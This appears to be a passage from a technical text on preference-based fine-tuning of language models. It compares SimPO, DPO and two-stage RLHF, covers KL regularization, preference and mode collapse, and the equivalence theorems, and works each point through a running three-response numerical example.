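Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, fits a policy directly to comparisons without a reward model or a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün derive its core from the entropy objective. The soft-optimal policy for a plain entropy bonus is proportional to exp(r/β), and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log π(y|x) + β log Z(x).

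When we put this into the Bradley–Terry model, the normalizer cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log π(y₁|x) − β log π(y₂|x)).

Fitting π to the comparisons under this formula is DPO with a uniform reference. In the running example with β = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9. SimPO's actual loss for a comparison has two additions:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ).

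SimPO divides each response's log probability by the response's length and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin γ. Çağatan and Akgün stress that neither addition follows from the entropy objective. Both are practical fixes, and the division by length prevents the policy from exploiting differences in length. It also makes β effectively differ between responses of different lengths, so the normalizer no longer cancels. The derivation is therefore exact only when the two responses have equal length and γ = 0.

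SimPO works offline even though the entropy objective works badly online, partly because offline training uses only responses already in the dataset, so the policy cannot earn reward for strange text of its own. SimPO's constant margin may also partly substitute for the reference policy. DPO predicts that the preferred response will win only if the policy favours it more strongly than the reference does, so the reference sets a different margin for every pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average of this margin over each batch stayed within a narrow range, which suggests that a constant could often replace it.

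That average may hide a lot of variation. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. Pairs where it favours the preferred response can cancel out pairs where it favours the rejected one in the average. SimPO can also overoptimize. On Pythia 1B, it did so for every margin tested at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and did well only at a lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

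### What β does to the odds

Since exp(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) is the fitted odds that raters prefer y to y′, the odds formula for the soft-optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x)/π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] · [P(y beats y′)/P(y′ beats y)]^{1/β}.

β is therefore an exponent on people's preferences. If the reference is indifferent between two responses and 55% of raters prefer the first, the policy's odds are 1.2 to 1 at β = 1 and about 55 to 1 at β = 0.05. This interpretation requires the reward to keep its original scale. Many developers rescale rewards before stage 2, as Çağatan and Akgün did, so the β in a published recipe is usually not the exponent in this formula.

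Here are the soft-optimal policies for A, B and C in the running example:

| β | Uniform reference | Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.21, 0.29, 0.50) | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) |
| 1 | (0.11, 0.22, 0.67) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.5 | (0.02, 0.10, 0.88) | (0.11, 0.22, 0.67) |
| 0.1 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) |

Raters prefer B to A by 2 to 1 and C to B by 3 to 1. With a uniform reference, only β = 1 reproduces these odds. With the actual reference, β = 0.5 reproduces them exactly, but only because the reference's odds happen to be the inverse of the raters' odds. Squaring the raters' odds and multiplying by the reference's therefore gives back the raters' odds. With a reference of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the policy at β = 0.5 would be (0.06, 0.13, 0.81), which favours C more than the raters' odds do.

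In general, a match requires the reference odds to equal the raters' odds raised to the power 1 − 1/β. A fixed reference meets this condition for every possible set of preferences exactly when β = 1, which makes the exponent zero, and the reference is uniform, which makes its odds all 1.

### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Xiao and colleagues argue that a policy should match people's preferences in this way when a question has no single right answer. In the extreme form of mismatch, which they call preference collapse, the policy virtually ignores a minority view, even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. Suppose the reference favours one response by 99 to 1 and 80% of raters prefer the other. At β = 1 the policy's odds are 99 to 4, so between these two responses it still produces the less popular response 96% of the time. Using a different divergence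 in the penalty does not remove the reference's influence.

They then look for a regularizer R that always produces a match. The policy maximizes Σ_i π_i (r_i + R(π_i)), and at the maximum r_i + (πR)′ must be the same for every response, where (πR)′ is the derivative of πR(π) at π_i. A matching policy has r_i = log π_i + constant. It follows that (πR)′ = −log π + constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

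The two constants add the same amount to the objective for every policy, which leaves a plain entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1. This objective produced gibberish with OPT-1.3B. The team's practical version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and a KL penalty elsewhere. In theory, the policy still matches preferences among the responses above the threshold.

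On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this method reduced the KL divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's odds on sampled pairs from 2.23 to 1.57. On OPT-1.3B, the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The closer match did not mean more randomness, since Llama's measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Its average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The experiment compared the policy with the reward model and did not test whether the output reflected the views of actual people.

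Developers also do not always want matching. If 90% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a matching policy gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time when choosing between the two. Matching the odds of individual texts also does not match the popularity of the opinions they express. If response A could be phrased in ten ways, each with the same reward as before, the policy would express A's opinion 10/18 ≈ 56% of the time instead of 11%, even though raters' opinions had not changed.

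### Whether the direction of KL causes mode collapse

Trained models often settle on one or a few of many good responses, a failure known as mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the problem is usually the target distribution itself. Mode collapse is commonly attributed instead to the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a policy only lightly for ignoring part of its target. This intuition comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks, where minimizing reverse KL fits one peak and minimizing forward KL spreads the curve over both. If the policy class is flexible enough to contain the target, the target minimizes both divergences.

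The odds formula shows when that target lacks variety. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better one is e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ times as likely. The worse one still has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, but no one will ever sample it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same solution that the optimum cannot collapse because it gives every response some probability, which is true only in the strict sense. A plain entropy bonus can also leave the worse response too unlikely to ever be sampled.

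When two responses have equal rewards, their odds stay at the reference's odds for any β, so lowering β never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. If the response with the higher reward is less likely under the reference, it overtakes the other only when β falls below a certain value. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

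Reversing the penalty to the forward form, KL(π_ref, π), also changes the target. The optimum becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is greater than the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the running example at β = 0.5, the optimum is (0.16, 0.13, 0.71), so C gets slightly more than the 0.67 it gets under the usual penalty. At β = 0.1, C gets 94% under the forward penalty and 99.995% under the usual one. The forward penalty can therefore preserve more or less variety than the usual one, depending on β.

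Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation, changes the rewards instead. It counts a response as good if its reward exceeds a threshold, and picks as the anchor z the good response that the reference model produces most often. Each good response y then gets the new reward r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), which makes all good responses equally probable under the optimal policy. If B and C count as good in the running example at β = 0.5, B is the anchor, C's reward falls from 1.79 to 1.24, and the optimal policy becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

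To test this on a language model, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With ordinary KL regularization, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Many runs with adjusted rewards produced both numbers about equally often. In a creative chat task, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 with RLOO to between 4.14 and 4.62, but the standard errors were about 0.25 and another measure of variety hardly changed.

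The experiment with two numbers supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds of 1 against 2, so an optimal policy would still have produced both unless those odds were already extreme. Training must have lost some of the variety. The running example shows how this can happen if A and B are both correct, with a reward of 1, and C is wrong, with a reward of 0. From the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one exact gradient step of size 1 without a penalty raises A's logit by 0.06 and B's by only 0.03, because A is more common. A's odds against B rise from 2 to 2.06 even though their rewards are equal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL term as only counteracting it. It proposes dividing each reward by the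 probability of the outcome.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, defend the older explanation. Their target is the starting model restricted to correct answers, which keeps the relative probabilities of those answers and so preserves their variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and varied only the divergence between the policy and this target. Settings near reverse KL gave the best results on a single attempt, while settings nearer to forward KL solved more of the 200 test problems within 256 attempts. GRPO, a standard method, made the model much better on the first attempt, but by 16 attempts the starting model had overtaken it.

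Because the target stayed the same, this experiment shows that the choice of divergence matters in practice, but not why. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether a limited network has a different optimum for each divergence or the divergences lead training along different paths. Variety can be lost in the target itself or in approximating it. When rewards differ and β is small, as is common with learned rewards, the target (the soft-optimal policy) has little variety, and approximating it better won't help. When many answers share the top reward, the target can be as varied as the reference's correct answers, and the loss arises in the approximation.

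### The KL term in current training

According to Lambert, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference is still the most popular regularizer and appears in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Developers often use other regularizers in one generation of a model and drop them in the next. Some use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference instead of the supervised model. This lets the policy move further from the supervised model in total. If a second round uses the first round's optimum as its reference and keeps the same reward and β, the result is the same as a single round with β halved.

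When a program can check the answers, some developers drop the penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues set β = 0 in most of their training and list three other examples from 2025, by Liu and colleagues, Mistral AI, and Yu and colleagues. The case for a penalty is weaker here because a learned reward can become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model, whereas a proof checker does not. Training without the reference model also saves memory and computation.

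Setting β to zero can produce a different policy from making it very small. Suppose now that only B and C are correct in the running example. As β approaches zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25), which keeps the reference's odds of 3 to 1 between B and C. At exactly zero, every policy that avoids A is optimal, including one that always answers B, and the training process determines which one results.

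A model trained without a penalty may still stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions with a low KL divergence from the original policy. Among the models they trained, this divergence also predicted how much each forgot of its earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). But this tendency did not preserve variety in the Lean experiments. GRPO without a KL term was highly accurate on single attempts but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. With β = 0.1, it improved single-attempt accuracy by less but kept roughly the starting model's coverage.

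## The two stages combined, and when a single stage gives the same policy

Stage 1 fits the reward without any policy, and stage 2 trains the policy without changing the reward. This separation depends on the data being comparisons. A method that learns from demonstrations has to fit the reward and the policy together.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, such as recordings of careful drivers. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a method needs some assumption about how the demonstrator acts. In the maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart developed, the demonstrator is soft-optimal. For text, with a plain entropy bonus and β = 1, the demonstrator writes response y with probability

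π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x,y))/Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′)).

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that this gives every possible demonstration some probability, so the model can treat an imperfect one as a random mistake.

The log likelihood of a demonstration is r(x,y) − log Z(x). To raise it, the reward of the demonstrated response must increase relative to the rewards of all other responses, including those nobody has written. For a reward with parameters θ, the gradient of the average log likelihood is

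E_demonstrations[∇r(x,y)] − E_{y∼π_r}[∇r(x,y)].

The second average is over responses from the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Each gradient step changes the reward, so the standard algorithm has to solve for the policy again after every step.

Solving a reinforcement learning problem for every reward update takes a lot of computation. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) instead alternate a single policy improvement with a single reward step. They prove that this approaches a stationary point of the likelihood, provided that the policy learns fast enough to track the changing reward. Each update takes less computation, but the method still can't fit the reward first and train the policy later.

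One can also arrive at the same method without assuming a reward. Suppose we describe each response by a list of features φ(y), and look for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average features match the demonstrations. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each matching condition. For a single prompt, this gives

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(E_π[φ] − E_demonstrations[φ]).

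For fixed multipliers θ, maximizing Λ over policies is entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with the linear reward θ·φ(y), whose weights are the multipliers. The maximum is log Z − θ·E_demonstrations[φ], which is the negative average log likelihood. The dual problem is to minimize this over θ, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood.

For example, suppose the only feature is the number of sources a response cites, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. In seven demonstrations, A appears twice and C five times, for an average of 10/7 sources. Maximum likelihood gives θ = ln 2, and the soft-optimal policy is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), which has the same average and the highest entropy of any policy with that average. Its entropy is 0.956, and the average log likelihood of the demonstrations is −0.956. Zeng and colleagues prove that these two quantities always match except for sign when the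 reward is linear, although their theorem as printed leaves out the minus sign. B gets a probability of 2/7 even though it was never demonstrated, because the fit uses only the average number of sources.

### Why a comparison needs no policy

Now suppose we show someone two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. If that person chooses like a soft-optimal demonstrator who can only produce one of these two, the probability of choosing y₁ is

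π_r(y₁|x)/(π_r(y₁|x) + π_r(y₂|x)) = e^{r(x,y₁)}/(e^{r(x,y₁)} + e^{r(x,y₂)}) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

Every term on the left contains the same factor 1/Z(x), which cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. One can therefore think of a comparison as a demonstration with only two options. Its normalizer has two terms, whereas that of a free demonstration of 24 GPT-2 tokens has about 10¹¹³. The gradient still subtracts an average over what the model predicts, but this average covers only the two responses being compared, so computing it doesn't require solving for a policy.

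The fitted reward therefore doesn't depend on β or the reference policy, so developers can use one reward model to try several penalty strengths or train policies of different sizes. A reward fitted to demonstrations would depend on what the developers assumed about the demonstrator's randomness and habits.

Gleave and Toyer note that demonstrations can leave the reward ambiguous in situations the demonstrator never reached. Asking people to compare behaviour in those situations can resolve the ambiguity, though it requires more mental effort from them.

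But when the reward is fitted in advance, its errors aren't corrected while the policy trains. In inverse reinforcement learning, the second term of the gradient lowers the reward of whatever the current policy produces too often. If the reward is too high for some strange kind of text, the policy starts to produce that text and the next reward update corrects the mistake. In two-stage RLHF, the policy finds such text only after stage 1 has ended, so correcting the reward requires new comparisons.

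### From the comparisons to the policy

The full procedure is a forward KL projection, then a change of variables, then a reverse KL projection. In the running example at β = 0.5, the change of variables turns the fitted reward (0, ln 2, ln 6) into the target (1/9, 2/9, 2/3). Stage 2 returns this target if the policy class contains it.

A reward error with little effect on the first projection can greatly change the second. An error of 0.1 in the reward difference between two responses changes the predicted chance of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points, but at β = 0.05 it multiplies the target's odds between them by e² ≈ 7.4.

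### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

The change of variables also works in the other direction. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward of π*. It requires only the probabilities that two language models assign to the response. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Here are the values in the running example at β = 0.5:

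| Response | π* | π_ref | Ratio | Implicit reward | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/9 | 0.6 | 0.185 | −0.84 | 0 |
| B | 2/9 | 0.3 | 0.741 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
| C | 2/3 | 0.1 | 6.667 | 0.95 | 1.79 |

B's implicit reward is higher than A's by 0.5 ln 4 = ln 2, and C's is higher than B's by 0.5 ln 9 = ln 3. These are the same reward differences learned in stage 1. For all three responses, the implicit reward is lower than r̂ by β log Z = 0.5 ln 5.4 ≈ 0.84.

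*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this change of variables does not restrict which preferences the method can express. It groups two rewards together if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, since they then predict the same choices and have the same soft-optimal policy. If the reference gives every response a positive probability, each group contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). To see why, note that such a reward must satisfy

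Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1,

because the terms of the sum are the probabilities π(y|x). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the group makes this true. Adding a further constant c(x) would multiply the sum by exp(c(x)/β), so c(x) must be zero. The implicit reward thus fixes the level of the reward separately for each prompt, which a single calibration average over all prompts cannot do.

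DPO uses this formula before anyone knows π*. For any trainable policy π, it takes the implicit reward as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss:

L_DPO(π) = −Σ_i log σ( β log(π(y_i⁺|x_i)/π_ref(y_i⁺|x_i)) − β log(π(y_i⁻|x_i)/π_ref(y_i⁻|x_i)) ).

The term β log Z(x) cancels because both responses share a prompt. Training needs no samples from the policy and no separate reward network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the method still has a reward model, which is the log ratio between the policy and the reference.

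The gradient has the same structure as in stage 1. Each comparison raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β times the probability of the wrong outcome under the current implicit reward. The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* suggest that leaving out this weight can make the model degenerate.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero. In the running example, the loss is then 166.4, as it was for equal rewards in stage 1. With one adjustable logit per response, DPO follows the same path as stage 1, except that its changes in reward are β² times as large for the same step size. At β = 0.5, a first DPO step of size 0.04 changes the implicit rewards by (−0.40, −0.05, 0.45), up to a common constant, which matches the first stage 1 step of size 0.01. This DPO step moves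 the policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.34, 0.34, 0.31), and further steps converge to (1/9, 2/9, 2/3) with a loss of 131.0. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so the paths will generally differ.

The method also extends to rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, each choice is between responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels from the probability of every choice.

Writing the reward in terms of a policy also simplifies learning from demonstrations. If r = log π for a policy π, then Z(x) = 1 for all parameters. The second term of the inverse reinforcement learning gradient becomes the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples, which is always zero, leaving only the supervised fine-tuning gradient. Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats each demonstration as preferred to a sample from the current policy. If SPIN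 uses a linear loss instead of the logistic one, its expected update is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning.

### The equivalence theorem without a reference policy

DPO and two-stage RLHF use the same formula in opposite directions, so one might expect them to produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this under idealized conditions. Their Theorem 2.2 covers the simplest case, with β = 1 and plain entropy regularization. For each policy π in the class Π, define the reward r_π(x,y) = log π(y|x), and let R(Π) be the set of these rewards. The direct method chooses

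π̂_mle = argmax over π in Π of Σ_i log σ(r_π(x_i, y_i⁺) − r_π(x_i, y_i⁻)).

The two-stage method first chooses r̂ from R by maximizing the same likelihood, then chooses a policy from Π by maximizing E_π[r̂] + H(π). The theorem is that if R = R(Π), both methods return the same policy.

The proof has three steps:

1. Both likelihood problems maximize the same function over the same set of rewards, so they have the same solution: r̂(x,y) = log π̂_mle(y|x).
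2. The soft-optimal policy for r̂ is proportional to exp(r̂(x,y)) = π̂_mle(y|x). These values already add up to 1, so the soft-optimal policy is π̂_mle.
3. Stage 2 finds the member of Π with the smallest reverse KL divergence from π̂_mle. Since π̂_mle belongs to Π, the smallest divergence is zero, and stage 2 returns π̂_mle.

In the running example, the direct fit gives the probabilities (1/9, 2/9, 6/9). Their logarithms differ by ln 2 and ln 3, just as the values of r̂ do, and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning on r̂ gives the same probabilities.

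Taken literally, R = R(Π) requires every reward model to satisfy Σ_y exp(r(x,y)) = 1, which an ordinary scalar output does not. But the proof still works if the two classes are equal up to a constant for each prompt.

Swamy and colleagues' assumption that every maximizer is unique matters more. They note that without it, the argument applies to sets of solutions. If we delete all comparisons that involve C, the direct method without a reference can return any policy of the form (t, 2t, 1 − 3t) with t between 0 and 1/3, because only the odds between A and B affect the likelihood. The two-stage method can return the same set of policies, one for each reward that stage 1 might assign to C. But one training run may return (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and another (0.01, 0.02, 0.97). If C had won every comparison, neither likelihood would have a maximizer, and the theorem would not apply.

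### The equivalence theorem with a reference policy

Theorem 2.3 replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards π_ref, again with β = 1. Let π*_mle be the policy that maximizes the likelihood without a reference, and π*_dpo the policy that maximizes the DPO likelihood, both among all possible policies and not just those in Π. If R = R(Π) and Π contains both policies, then

π*_dpo = argmax over π in Π of E_π[r̂] − KL(π, π_ref).

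The proof now needs realizability because R(Π) contains the rewards log π, whereas DPO searches among the rewards log(π/π_ref). These can be different sets when Π is limited. If Π contains π*_mle, then r̂ is the best of all possible rewards, and r̂ = log π*_mle up to a constant for each prompt. When DPO can use any policy, log(π/π_ref) can also represent any reward, up to the same kind of constant. The two fits must therefore agree:

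π*_dpo(y|x) = π*_mle(y|x) π_ref(y|x)/Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π*_mle(y|x) π_ref(y|x).

This is the soft-optimal policy for r̂. Since Π contains it, the reverse KL projection in stage 2 returns it unchanged.

The published proof leaves out Z(x) at this point, so its equation gives probabilities that do not add up to 1. In the running example, multiplying (1/9, 2/9, 6/9) by (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives 1/15 for each response, a total of 0.2. Dividing by that total gives the correct policy, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The omission does not affect the conclusion, because the missing factor is the same for all responses to a prompt.

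The two theorems rest on these premises:

| Premise | Meaning | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Same likelihood | Both methods fit the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss | Both |
| Isomorphic classes | R and Π express the same rewards, up to a constant for each prompt | Both |
| Matching regularization | Stage 2 uses the same β and reference as the implicit reward | Both |
| Deterministic transitions | Some policy can produce the soft-optimal distribution exactly | Both |
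| Exact optimization | Each maximum exists, and training finds it | Both |
| Uniqueness | Each problem has one solution, or one compares sets of solutions | Both |
| Realizability | Π contains π*_mle and π*_dpo | 2.3 only |

The separate realizability premise is unnecessary if R contains exactly the rewards β log(π/π_ref) for policies π in Π, up to a constant for each prompt. The three steps for Theorem 2.2 then work for any β and any reference with positive probabilities. Stage 1 finds the implicit reward of the best DPO policy in Π, that policy is soft-optimal for the reward, and stage 2 returns it. Theorem 2.3 needs realizability only because it matches the reward class to log π without the reference.

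Neither version describes a standard reward model, which is a network with a scalar output and no built-in connection to π_ref. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues start both models from the same checkpoint and add one linear layer to make the reward model. The two classes are then similar but not necessarily isomorphic, so Swamy cautions in a lecture that the two methods may not produce identical policies.

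The theorems do not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, and they hold for any amount of data and any coverage. They establish only that the two policies are the same, not that either is good. For example, with the preference cycle in which each response won half its comparisons, stage 1 gives equal rewards, so stage 2 returns the reference policy. DPO returns it too, because equal implicit rewards minimize its loss.

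### Whether the reference must already favour good answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF-optimal policy to give each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The KL penalty can keep the policy from doing so if the reference strongly favours a bad answer.

We can test the claim on the running example at β = 2. Raters prefer C to A by 6 to 1, but the soft-optimal policy, (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), still gives A the highest probability, so the condition fails. Even so, C's implicit reward under this policy exceeds A's by 2 ln(1.93/0.788) ≈ 1.79 = ln 6. The policy fits all three observed frequencies exactly, so it minimizes the DPO loss, and DPO and RLHF still agree.

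The counterexample of Yang and colleagues considers only labels in favour of the preferred response. With such labels, raising that response's probability always lowers the DPO loss, so DPO never settles at the soft-optimal policy. In the running example, however, A won 10 of its 70 comparisons with C, and those wins limit how far C's odds rise. Had C won every comparison with both A and B, the DPO loss would keep falling as C's odds rose, but the stage 1 loss would also keep falling as C's reward rose, so C's fitted reward would grow without limit. Yang and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF on the true reward, which stays finite, rather than with RLHF on the reward fitted to the same labels. They also accept in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

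Their concern about the outcome is still reasonable, because with either method a policy can fit the comparisons perfectly and keep producing the response that most raters reject. They add a margin to the loss to move the policy away from the soft-optimal one. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 35.1% with their method and 34.0% with DPO.

### Whether a reward model can add information

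When Swamy and colleagues ask why a separate reward model should help at all, they rely on the data-processing inequality. Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. If each step in a chain depends only on the result of the previous step, no later result can reveal more about the starting point than an earlier one. Two-stage RLHF forms such a chain:

people's preferences → comparisons → reward model → policy.

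If I denotes mutual information, then

I(preferences; policy) ≤ I(preferences; reward model) ≤ I(preferences; comparisons).

Generating new responses in stage 2 does not get around this limit. The policy samples them at random and the reward model scores them, so the scores add no information beyond what the reward model learned from the comparisons.

However, the inequality compares each method with the raw data and does not rank the methods against each other. DPO also computes its policy from the comparisons, and it can lose information too. For example, multiplying all the counts in the running example by ten would make C's lead over A much more certain but would change neither r̂ nor the DPO policy, so both methods lose information about how much evidence there is. When the equivalence theorem applies, each result can be computed from the other, so the two contain the same information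 about people's preferences.

The chain also assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about preferences. A reward model that starts from a different pretrained network, or trains on additional comparisons, may contain information that the DPO policy lacks. The inequality also does not limit how useful the information can become. A solved Sudoku contains no more information than the puzzle and the rules, but it is much easier to use. When the sources are identical, then, training in two stages cannot add evidence about preferences, but it could still learn better from the evidence available.

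### Testing the objective behind both methods

Swamy and colleagues introduce their theorems with a single objective for fine-tuning, which also appears in Swamy's lecture:

minimize over π in Π: KL(data, π) + β KL(π, π_ref).

The first term measures how well the policy fits the data, and the second keeps it close to the reference policy. For Theorem 2.2, they set β = 1 and replace the second term with −H(π). They argue that direct and two-stage methods both minimize the sum of these two terms, but by different procedures. Under the theorem, however, both methods return the policy that maximizes the likelihood alone, so we should check whether this policy also minimizes the sum.

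For comparisons, the first term is the average Bradley–Terry loss with log π as the reward, apart from a constant. In the running example, the values are:

| Policy for (A, B, C) | Average loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (1/9, 2/9, 6/9) | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.30 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.69 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Minimizer of the sum (0.23, 0.32, 0.45) | 0.60 | 1.06 | −0.46 |

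The maximum-likelihood policy does not minimize the sum, and it does worse than even the uniform policy, which ignores the raters. In general, moving a maximum-likelihood policy very slightly towards the uniform distribution raises the entropy and has almost no effect on the loss. When the choice of policy is unrestricted, the same policy can therefore minimize both the loss and the sum only if it is uniform.

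The size of the discrepancy depends on the scale of the loss. If we sum the loss over all 240 comparisons instead of averaging it, the entropy has much less influence, and the minimizer is about (0.112, 0.224, 0.664), which is close but not equal to the maximum-likelihood policy. The objective with a reference has the same problem. DPO already includes π_ref in its implicit reward, so adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss would count the reference twice and move the policy closer to π_ref.

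The theorems are unaffected, because their proofs do not use the combined objective. In two-stage training, the entropy bonus is added to the expected reward, not to the fit to the data, so it converts the reward into a policy and does not make the fit to the comparisons more cautious. Without the bonus, stage 2 would always answer C, the response with the highest reward. With a coefficient of 1, the log odds between responses equal their reward differences, which reverses the step from log probabilities to rewards. With a coefficient of 0.5, the policy would no longer match the direct fit.

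The combined objective is more useful as a description of what a developer might want when the comparisons leave part of the policy undetermined. If no comparisons involve C, every policy of the form (t, 2t, 1 − 3t) fits the data equally well. Adding a very small entropy term to the likelihood fit would select the most random of these, about (0.22, 0.44, 0.35). Two-stage training doesn't select the most random policy in this way. Stage 1 gives C some reward, perhaps the one it had at the start of training, and stage 2 uses it like any other reward.

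## What changes when the models cannot represent the ideal answer

The equivalence theorems apply only if the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy, or if the reward and policy classes express the same rewards. A network with finitely many parameters may satisfy neither condition. To isolate the effect, suppose comparisons are unlimited, both methods optimize exactly, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward r.

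The last assumption excludes a separate problem that larger models would not solve. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds DPO's excess loss by two terms. The first is the error in approximating the best score with the available scores, which larger networks can make as small as desired. The second measures how far the raters' log odds are from adding up to zero around triples of responses, and it does not depend on the network's size.

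Even a small restriction on the policy can make the two methods produce different policies. In the running example at β = 0.5, take (0, ln 2, ln 6) as the true reward and suppose that the policy must be proportional to (0.6e^{−θ}, 0.3, 0.1e^{θ}) for some number θ. The implicit reward of such a policy always places B exactly halfway between A and C, but the true reward of B is ln 2 above A and ln 3 below C. Under DPO, the implicit reward rises by 0.89 from A to B and again from B to C. Under Stage 2, given the true reward, each step is 0.97. The objective J is 0.834 for DPO, 0.837 for the two-stage method and 0.843 for the soft-optimal policy, so the disagreement hardly matters here, though it matters a lot in other cases.

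### Two ways of approximating the same reward

Both methods can be seen as fitting the implicit reward to the true one. For two responses y and y′, let Δ be the difference in true reward and Δ_π the difference in the implicit reward of the current policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, rewrite the gradient of the stage 2 objective as

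∇J = ½ E_{y,y′∼π}[(Δ − Δ_π) · (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x))].

This follows from the policy-gradient formula, in which the penalized reward of a response is its true reward minus its implicit reward. One uses the penalized reward of a second sample as the baseline and averages over the two orders. The DPO update is proportional to

E_{(y,y′)∼data}[(σ(Δ) − σ(Δ_π)) · (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x))].

Stage 2 therefore reduces squared errors in reward differences on pairs that the policy produces, while DPO reduces errors in the predicted chance of winning on pairs in the dataset. If some policy in the class has Δ_π = Δ for every pair, both updates are zero at that policy. If none does, some errors remain, and the two methods trade them off differently. For example, if the true difference is 12 and the implicit difference is 4, the reward error is 8 but the error in the chance of winning is less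 than 0.02, so DPO does little to correct it.

### The four cases

Shi and colleagues compare the methods by the value of J under the true reward. The comparison has four cases, depending on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy.

One example can illustrate all four. Three responses have true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. A restricted class describes responses by features, and the features of response 3 are the average of the other two responses' features. Any reward in such a class places response 3 halfway between responses 1 and 2, and so does the implicit reward of any policy in it. The restricted policies also keep the odds between responses 1 and 2 below e⁴ ≈ 55 in either direction. For these numbers, J comes out as follows:

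| Restricted class | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Policy only | 9.93 | 8.00 |
| Reward only | 8.00 | 11.59 |
| Both, in the same way | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The reference policy scores 8.00, so wherever that figure appears, training has achieved nothing.

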